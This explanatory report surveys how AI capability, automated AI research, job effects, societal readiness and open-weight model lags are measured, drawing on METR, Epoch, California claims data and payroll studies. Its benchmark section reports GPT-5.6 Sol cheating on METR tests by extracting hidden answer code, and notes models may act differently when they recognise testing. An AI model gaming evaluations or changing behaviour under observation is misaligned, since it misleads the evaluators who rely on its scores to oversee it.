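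In a trial METR ran in early 2025, AI slowed experienced software developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. That result applies to early 2025 tools and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. By the time researchers have recruited people, run a trial and published it, developers may have moved on to much better models.

It may also be getting harder to find people who will work without AI. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

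Companies often survey their staff instead, but people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of automated research. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

### Evidence on automated AI research

AI companies publish more data on their own research than on almost any other kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March 2026. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to iXBT.

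IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which models beat people by a wide margin at speeding up AI training within a fixed time. In another, an open-ended AI safety project, models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. Two people are too few to show how AI compares with researchers in general.

Measures of activity tend to exaggerate AI's effect. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. But METR estimated from benchmark scores that the overall speed-up was only 1.9-fold.

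This difference may arise because the remaining human work limits the pace. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times faster. Researchers may also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

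A simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, according to IFP. That figure does not show how much faster AI would then improve. As of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities overall.

METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up came three months after Epoch's finding and covered only Anthropic. It also included three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Epoch could not have tested these, so both findings could be right.

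### Telling acceleration from trend

Progress is accelerating when time horizons double faster than before or, on an index, when models gain more points per year than before. A record score is not evidence of acceleration, because time horizons grow even when progress is steady.

A change in the growth trend of AI time horizons can take many months to detect. Suppose horizons double every 196 days on one trend and every 3.6 months on another. If both trends start from the same horizon, the faster one takes about eight months to reach twice the length of the slower one. A factor of two is often within the error of a single METR estimate, so analysts need results from several models before they can be confident that the trend has changed.

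They also need to distinguish a lasting change in the rate of progress from a one-off jump. After a jump, models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas if progress has accelerated, models keep moving further ahead of the old trend. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that they fitted quite well with a jump at the Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's 1.9-fold estimate.

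To show that AI caused an acceleration, analysts have to rule out other explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, and thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

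A general acceleration would also appear at several companies, in independent tests, and on work that is hard to check automatically. Epoch AI found that several measures accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that this might apply mainly to mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train models on checkable answers. More recent evidence from OpenAI is weak. By the company's own version of Epoch's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% more than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, but the two figures cover different periods.

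Analysts can also look for effects outside the laboratories. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software vulnerabilities rose much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The reports credited AI with most of the extra discoveries for the software projects cURL and OpenSSL but only a small share for Firefox and Microsoft, although people may not always mention using it. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warned that mistakes probably remained.

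### Why scores can mislead

A test saturates when the best models can do almost everything in it, and it can then no longer show which model is better or how fast models are improving. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it needed the longer tasks in the November update to measure newer models. Such tasks are expensive to make because someone has to spend days doing each one to find out how long it takes.

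A score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. They choose which software tools it can use and how much text it can generate before answering. METR tries different set-ups on a small practice set before running its full test. Testers who skip this step could give a capable model a low score. These choices also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI used different reasoning settings when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered 122 tasks, compared with 113 for Fable.

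Some models cheat on the tests used to measure their abilities. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers had earlier rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

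Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

Finally, results for public models are only a minimum estimate of what AI companies' best models can do. When METR estimated the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, it thought the best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more.

### Single tries and consistent success

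Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A stricter measure gives the model several tries and counts a question only if every answer is right. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. A single-try average would also have given it credit for questions it got right only some of the time.

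The consistent score matters more for decisions about relying on AI. If a benefits office uses a system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the system will complete a 20-step case without a mistake only 54% of the time. Consistency also matters more for job-loss milestones, because employers are unlikely to replace a clerk with software that often needs correcting. METR's 80% horizon is a better guide than its 50% horizon, but even an 80% success rate is too low for paying invoices. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Planners who need that level of reliability will have to write their own tests.

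For many kinds of misuse, the best result from many attempts matters more than consistency. A criminal trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether an attack has worked, and can try again if it has not. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less in practice. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Consistency matters more for biological weapons, because a failed laboratory step can set work back by weeks and may be hard to diagnose.

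### What a monitoring body can report

A body that monitors AI capabilities should report a range, a confidence level and the date it tested the models. It should also say whether it tested unreleased models. The confidence level should cover more than statistical error. For example, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up at Anthropic applies only to benchmark scores. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up on well-specified tasks, based on its own judgement.

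For Claude Opus 4.6, a responsible statement in March 2026 could have read:

The best public model tested has an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks (95% confidence interval 5 to 66 hours), meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take humans 12 hours. This estimate is probably too high because of errors in the measured human times. There is low confidence that the result applies to other kinds of work. AI companies probably have stronger models that they have not released.

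If a government had set a threshold of 24 hours, this result would not have shown whether the model had reached it, and the monitoring body would have needed to say so.

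## Measuring how AI is changing society

To track how AI is changing society, planners need to measure who uses AI, what harm it has done, what is happening to jobs, and how well society could cope with a shock. Capability scores cannot show these changes because, for example, accounts clerks may keep their jobs for years after an AI system can process invoices.

### Adoption, usage and incidents

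Adoption surveys ask firms or workers whether they use AI. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains.

Surveys are even less reliable as a guide to future jobs. Genre and Parpais report that the French firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This need not mean that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on it.

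AI companies can see what people use their systems for. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its model Claude by work task, and separates those in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. Such data are more detailed than a survey, but they cover only one company's customers and show only each task's share of usage. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, translators' share would fall even if they used it as much as before.

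Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020, relies heavily on press coverage, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. These databases help find kinds of harm that nobody had planned for, but they are poor at showing whether harm is becoming more common, because journalists miss most private harm and may report more cases when AI is in the news. The number of reports also depends on how much people use AI. If reports rose by 50% while use doubled, the number of reports relative to use would fall by a quarter.

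### How the California tracker works

Labour statistics measure one social effect, job loss, more directly. In June 2026 California became the first US state to track unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or is observed doing. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the California AI-Unemployment Tracker with the state's Employment Development Department. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results.

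Unemployment insurance pays eligible laid-off workers up to half their previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Claimants pick their last occupation from a menu, and the researchers match it to two exposure scores.

The potential score is based on whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A team of OpenAI and academic researchers had rated 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if the model could save that much time alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not do so. The occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by importance:

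E = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of task i, on a scale of 1 to 5, and sᵢ is its score. A technical appendix by Hyman and colleagues gives a simplified example for gambling cage operators, who exchange chips for cash. Their three tasks are equally important and score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the occupation scores 0.5.

The observed score comes from Claude conversations in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers divide each task's share of conversations equally among the occupations that perform it, then add up each occupation's portions. Suppose 60% of conversations were about recording sales, 30% about executing sales and 10% about logging phone calls. Cage operators do all three tasks, and online merchants do the first two. The cage operators would score 55% (30 + 15 + 10) and the merchants 45% (30 + 15). In the same example, the merchants score 1 on the potential measure,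 twice the cage operators' score.

In the real data, the two measures have a moderate correlation of 0.55. They differ widely for some occupations:

| Occupation | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100% | 0.36% |
| Computer programmers | 95% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
| Interpreters and translators | 88% | 0.62% |

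The observed scores are small because they are shares of all Claude use, so the figure for programmers does not mean that AI does 6% of their work.

California's claims data use broader occupational groups than the exposure scores do. The researchers therefore average the scores within each group, weighted by how many Californians worked in each occupation in May 2021. For example, the group for computing and account-recording occupations averages 0.53 and includes bookkeeping clerks (0.80), stock clerks (0.18) and a small number of sports officials (0.31).

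Claims count as high-exposure if the group's score is in the top quarter (at least 0.49 on the potential measure). All claims from the computing and account-recording group therefore count as high-exposure, including those from stock clerks, whose own score would have put them in the moderate band. This mixing makes it harder to see a difference between exposed and unexposed workers. The exact cut-off seems to matter less. When Hyman and colleagues narrowed the high-exposure group to the top 10%, 5% or 1%, the spikes became more pronounced but the overall trend stayed the same.

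### Results for California

High-exposure occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a difference that Hyman and colleagues found was not statistically significant. They also found no statewide surge in claims from these occupations between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. Claims from the high-, moderate- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel. Even a real rise in the share would be hard to interpret, because it could happen if more Californians worked in exposed occupations, even if those workers were no more likely than before to lose their jobs.

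Later updates have not changed this picture. According to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), high-exposure claims averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026, 1.3% below the previous figure. Monthly changes need careful reading because seasonal adjustment can reverse their direction. In September, the unadjusted average fell by 4.4%, while seasonally adjusted claims rose slightly. Anyone who sets a threshold on this tracker therefore has to specify which series it applies to.

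The statewide total does not show increases in some groups. Claims from people with bachelor's degrees in high-exposure occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still above the November 2022 level. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from high-exposure occupations rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

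Claims also rose in two industries with many technology workers, professional services and information. But claims in the information industry had returned to their earlier level by late 2025, according to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026). A correction after the pandemic hiring boom could explain this temporary rise at least as well as AI could, since AI kept improving.

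Hyman and colleagues checked whether the tracker could detect layoffs they already knew about. They chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and took the planned dates from legally required notices. Before the layoffs, former staff of the six employers filed around 100 claims a week in total. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and stayed high afterwards, and a disproportionate number came from workers in high-exposure occupations. Allowing for normal turnover, about 58% of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks.

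The check shows that a large layoff of exposed workers appears quickly in the data, although about four in ten of the affected workers do not show up. It does not show that the tracker can identify layoffs caused by AI, because the spike would have looked the same if the same employers had dismissed the same people over falling sales.

Exposure scores describe an occupation and don't show whether a particular employer had adopted AI. The rise among graduates and in the Bay Area could also reflect higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI chatbots cannot explain why the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic is a less convincing explanation for claims that were still high in 2026, but they do not attribute those claims to AI.

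Data on which firms use AI would help. Hyman and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI. But this comparison can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster or planning cuts.

### Looking for people who were never hired

An employer can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Unemployment claims don't capture these cuts, because the people who would have been hired haven't lost a job. New graduates often have too little work history to qualify for benefits, and the tracker's public chart leaves out people aged 16 to 25 because they file too few claims to show a reliable trend. The chart also misses freelancers, people who find new work quickly and people who stop looking.

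Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for employers. They followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026 and divided occupations into fifths by potential AI exposure.

They found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall after November 2022, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

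The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This finding and the higher claims among exposed graduates in California can both be true, because they measure different things. Departures include resignations, so a fall in those could hide a rise in layoffs. The California claims also cover graduates of all ages.

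The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear to the same degree where they mostly use it as an aid. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

Critics have suggested other causes, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

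Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Jobs for graduates may have become scarcer for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early descriptive indicators and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

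Evidence from France is similar. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. But the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

Canadian data are less consistent with an AI effect. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports on a Statistics Canada study that compared hiring rates in the six months before November 2022 with those in the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low AI exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more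 in the vulnerable jobs.

Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so employers may have been correcting for having hired too many people then. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, also pointed to US tariffs and changes in immigration, which make AI's effect hard to isolate.

Canada shows why a government should not rely on layoff data alone. *The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian research centre CSLS, estimates that weak hiring accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment. A tracker based on layoffs would have missed almost all of that rise, whether or not AI caused it.

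The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour research organisation. In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported the institute's finding that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The institute attributed the shortfall to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, so it is too high if white-collar job growth was going to slow anyway.

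Data from job advertisements are more encouraging. *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) describes an analysis of 155 million US postings, in which the entry-level share rose to 12.6% in 2025. But employers don't fill every job they advertise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Payroll records are better evidence because they show who was paid.

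The studies provide strong evidence that young people in several countries are finding it harder to get hired, and weaker evidence that AI is responsible. A labour ministry that wanted early warning would need to measure layoffs and also hiring by age and occupation. It would also need to compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, since Canada's fall in youth hiring would look like an AI effect if only the exposed jobs were examined.

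### Asking employers

Employers know better than statisticians why they cut jobs, so governments have begun to ask them. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, closures and long-distance relocations. A mass layoff is one that affects 50 or more employees at a site that has employed at least 75 people in the past year. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds questions about AI to the notice from 1 January 2027.

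The new rules apply when AI or other automated technology causes job losses "in whole or in substantial part", according to National Law Review (2026). The employer must then state:

- how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which sites
- which of the workers' job functions it will automate
- what type of technology it is using
- at the top of the notice, that the notice is for a technology displacement

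The Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter. It must also report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. With the notices, officials would know in advance when and where a layoff will happen and which occupations it will affect. This could help them plan support for displaced workers.

A proposed federal law, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job effects to the Department of Labor every quarter (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The department would publish the results. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee (U.S. Congress, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025).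 The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Both measures depend on the employer's own account of the cause. Suppose a company loses a large customer, buys a chatbot and dismisses 60 support staff. Its managers could honestly blame the lost customer, the chatbot or both, and the law sets no percentage at which a cause becomes "substantial". Employers don't have to provide evidence for any of the four items that SB 951 adds to the notice.

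Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in redundancies. A company that wants to impress investors may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient than to admit that it hired too many people. DG Trésor says that firms sometimes cite AI adoption to hide other reasons for redundancies. A company that fears bad publicity or new regulation may instead play down AI's role. The quarterly totals could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows which is more likely.

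Officials could check the explanations in some of the notices. If a company blamed AI but then advertised the same jobs again, or could not name a system that did the work, its explanation would be doubtful. If it blamed falling sales while its output grew with fewer staff, AI might have played a larger part than the company admitted. National Law Review advises employers to document how far AI contributed to each job cut, and those records would make such checks easier if the state could obtain them.

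Even if employers reported honestly, the notices would leave large gaps. SB 951 does not cover a firm with 40 employees, a layoff of 30 people at a larger site, or a company that stops hiring. The hiring effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured would produce no notices. Disclosure can help explain individual layoffs, but the total number of technology notices would be a poor measure of how AI is changing employment.

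### Measuring readiness

Two countries can face the same AI-assisted cyberattack and suffer very different losses. One may have offline backups and enough specialists to restore its hospitals' computers in a day, while the other has neither. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is an attempt to measure such differences before an attack, using indicators in three categories.

Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more serious, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity means the resources available immediately after harm occurs, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The framework's first version deals only with cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, so a government could not use it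 to judge whether it was ready for job losses.

Many of these qualities are hard to observe, so assessors have to use substitutes. For example, the framework suggests using the number of people on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals. But a country could have many GitHub users and still lack people who can repair a hospital network.

The framework's creators used public data to try it on Australia in an exploratory trial. They identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological weapons, and a stronger cyber workforce. They did not attempt an overall score, and they found it difficult to judge whether Australia was resilient enough without a standard for comparison. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can place Australia above another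 country without showing that either is prepared. They also found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed data. Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to measure what companies contribute to resilience against risks from AI agents, and tried it in one illustrative case study.

For biological risks, the Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness for epidemics. The index's 2019 edition, published months before the COVID-19 pandemic, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. Both then had higher death rates than many countries ranked far below them.

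Two countries are not enough to judge an index, and studies of more countries have produced conflicting results. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the proportion of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher scores did have fewer excess deaths, after correcting for under-reporting and differences in age. Some of these researchers had helped produce the index, but their corrections addressed real problems, since countries with weak health systems tend to count a smaller share of their deaths.

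A readiness index mainly records what a country has, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. In a pandemic, the outcome also depends on whether leaders use those resources in time and whether the public cooperates. The same is likely true of a cyberattack, where a written response plan is of little use if nobody has the authority to disconnect an infected network. Governments can use the index to find missing equipment or staff, but they need exercises to test whether people can use what is there. One exercise could measure how long each hospital takes to restore its patient records from a backup.

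## Estimating how much time there is to prepare

To decide when a reform has to start, planners need to estimate how long they have before a capability becomes widely available. Toner proposed the adaptation buffer as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI away from most people indefinitely. She compares indefinite restriction to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects long-term limits on a given level of AI capability to become similarly more invasive and less effective.

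Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, one of which is to make better forecasts so that it starts earlier. For example, AI companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. Toner treated this as a clear forecast and argued that work on defences should begin at once.

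Modest delays to wide release extend the buffer. Companies already keep their most advanced models closed, and open-weight models of similar ability follow after months or years. Toner wants to keep this gap. Anthropic used it deliberately when it released its Mythos model in 2026. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans.

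### Whether a reform will be ready in time

A reform is ready in time if:

buffer > time to detect + time to decide + time to implement

Suppose a government fears that AI agents with a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, could carry out long cyberattacks on water companies. Replacing the companies' old control software would take 24 months: 2 to assess the evidence, 6 to decide and 16 to do the work. The best model today has a horizon of 8 hours.

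The horizon has to grow 20-fold, which takes log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. A 160-hour model arrives in about 30 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in about 17 months if it doubles every four. Assuming for now that attackers can misuse the model as soon as it comes out, perhaps with a jailbreak, the reform finishes six months early in the first case and seven months late in the second.

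Both speeds are close to published estimates, and the government might need about nine months to tell which is correct. By then, only eight months would remain at the faster speed. An error in the starting point matters just as much. If the best model's true horizon is 16 hours, a 160-hour model is one doubling closer, and the reform would be about a month late even at the slower speed.

In this example, the government starts preparing on the basis of a forecast, before any model has the capability it fears. The table shows what happens if the government starts earlier or waits for confirmation. It also shows what happens without the assumption about jailbreaks, if attackers instead have to wait six months for an open-weight model to catch up.

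| Best model's horizon when work starts | Time until an open-weight model reaches 160 hours, doubling every 7 months | The same, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 48 months | 30 months |
| 8 hours | 36 months | 23 months |
| 160 hours (milestone confirmed) | 6 months | 6 months |

If the government waits for confirmation, the reform is 18 months late at either speed. If it starts at 8 hours, the reform misses the faster deadline by only one month. A slightly longer delay before open release would recover that month, as would making part of the six-month decision in advance. Starting at 2.5 hours works at both speeds, but the forecast then has to extend six doublings ahead, and the work is more likely to prove unnecessary.

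### How far open-weight models trail

The six-month lag in the example is close to recent estimates for hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lag estimates for several skills, including one based on a cyber index.

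*How far behind are open models* measures, on 17 benchmarks, the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied a similar idea to a single general index.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months for the better open model |
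| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A general index | 3.4 months |

The difference between scores on public and private questions suggests that developers of open models train on the public ones, intentionally or not. If so, their models are further behind on real work than most of these figures suggest. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the private questions secret, and faulty hosting can also lower scores on those questions.

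The sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found that the general lag had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models match, but planners want to know when open models will match today's best closed ones. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking skills that Mythos made in April.

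Planners should be most careful with developers' own comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi-K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer selected and published.

Even the longest estimate, ten months, is less than half the time the water companies need. A reform that takes two years therefore has to start before there is proof that the capability exists.

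### How fast a capability gets cheaper

A dangerous capability spreads further when it is cheap to use. AISI compared the prices of closed models with those of later open models, using tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

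The price therefore fell by 60% in one comparison and 98% in the other, which is too wide a range to estimate a reliable annual rate. These are advertised prices, and part of the difference may come from the profit margins of the closed models' developers. V4-Pro also did worse than Opus 4.5 on the simulated attacks, so an attacker who bought the cheaper model would have a somewhat less capable tool.

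Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A person can run such a model at home, where no company can monitor its use.

### Attackers and employers

An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, without first reorganizing management or retraining staff. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

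Defenders often need time to adapt. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Both could be right, because a good defence can spread quickly among technology companies but slowly among hospitals.

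The time to prepare for misuse ends roughly when attackers can get the model, but for economic effects it lasts until employers have changed how they work.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades because each stage, from building products to changing how organisations work, has its own speed limit.

AI products take time to develop because a system that works in tests may be unreliable in use. A game-playing AI can improve within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them into harder traffic only as the cars became safer. Developers may also have to learn what employees know separately in each industry or even each firm, because much of it is unwritten.

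Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly where mistakes can hurt people. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, shows why buyers are careful. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

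Adoption is slower than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Organisations change more slowly still. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

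### Adoption in 2026

Surveys from 2026 mostly fit this account. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over the next three years.

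Small businesses show the same pattern. In a Goldman Sachs survey reported by The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the 2,473 respondents used AI, but 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce. All respondents had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may be keener on new technology than other owners.

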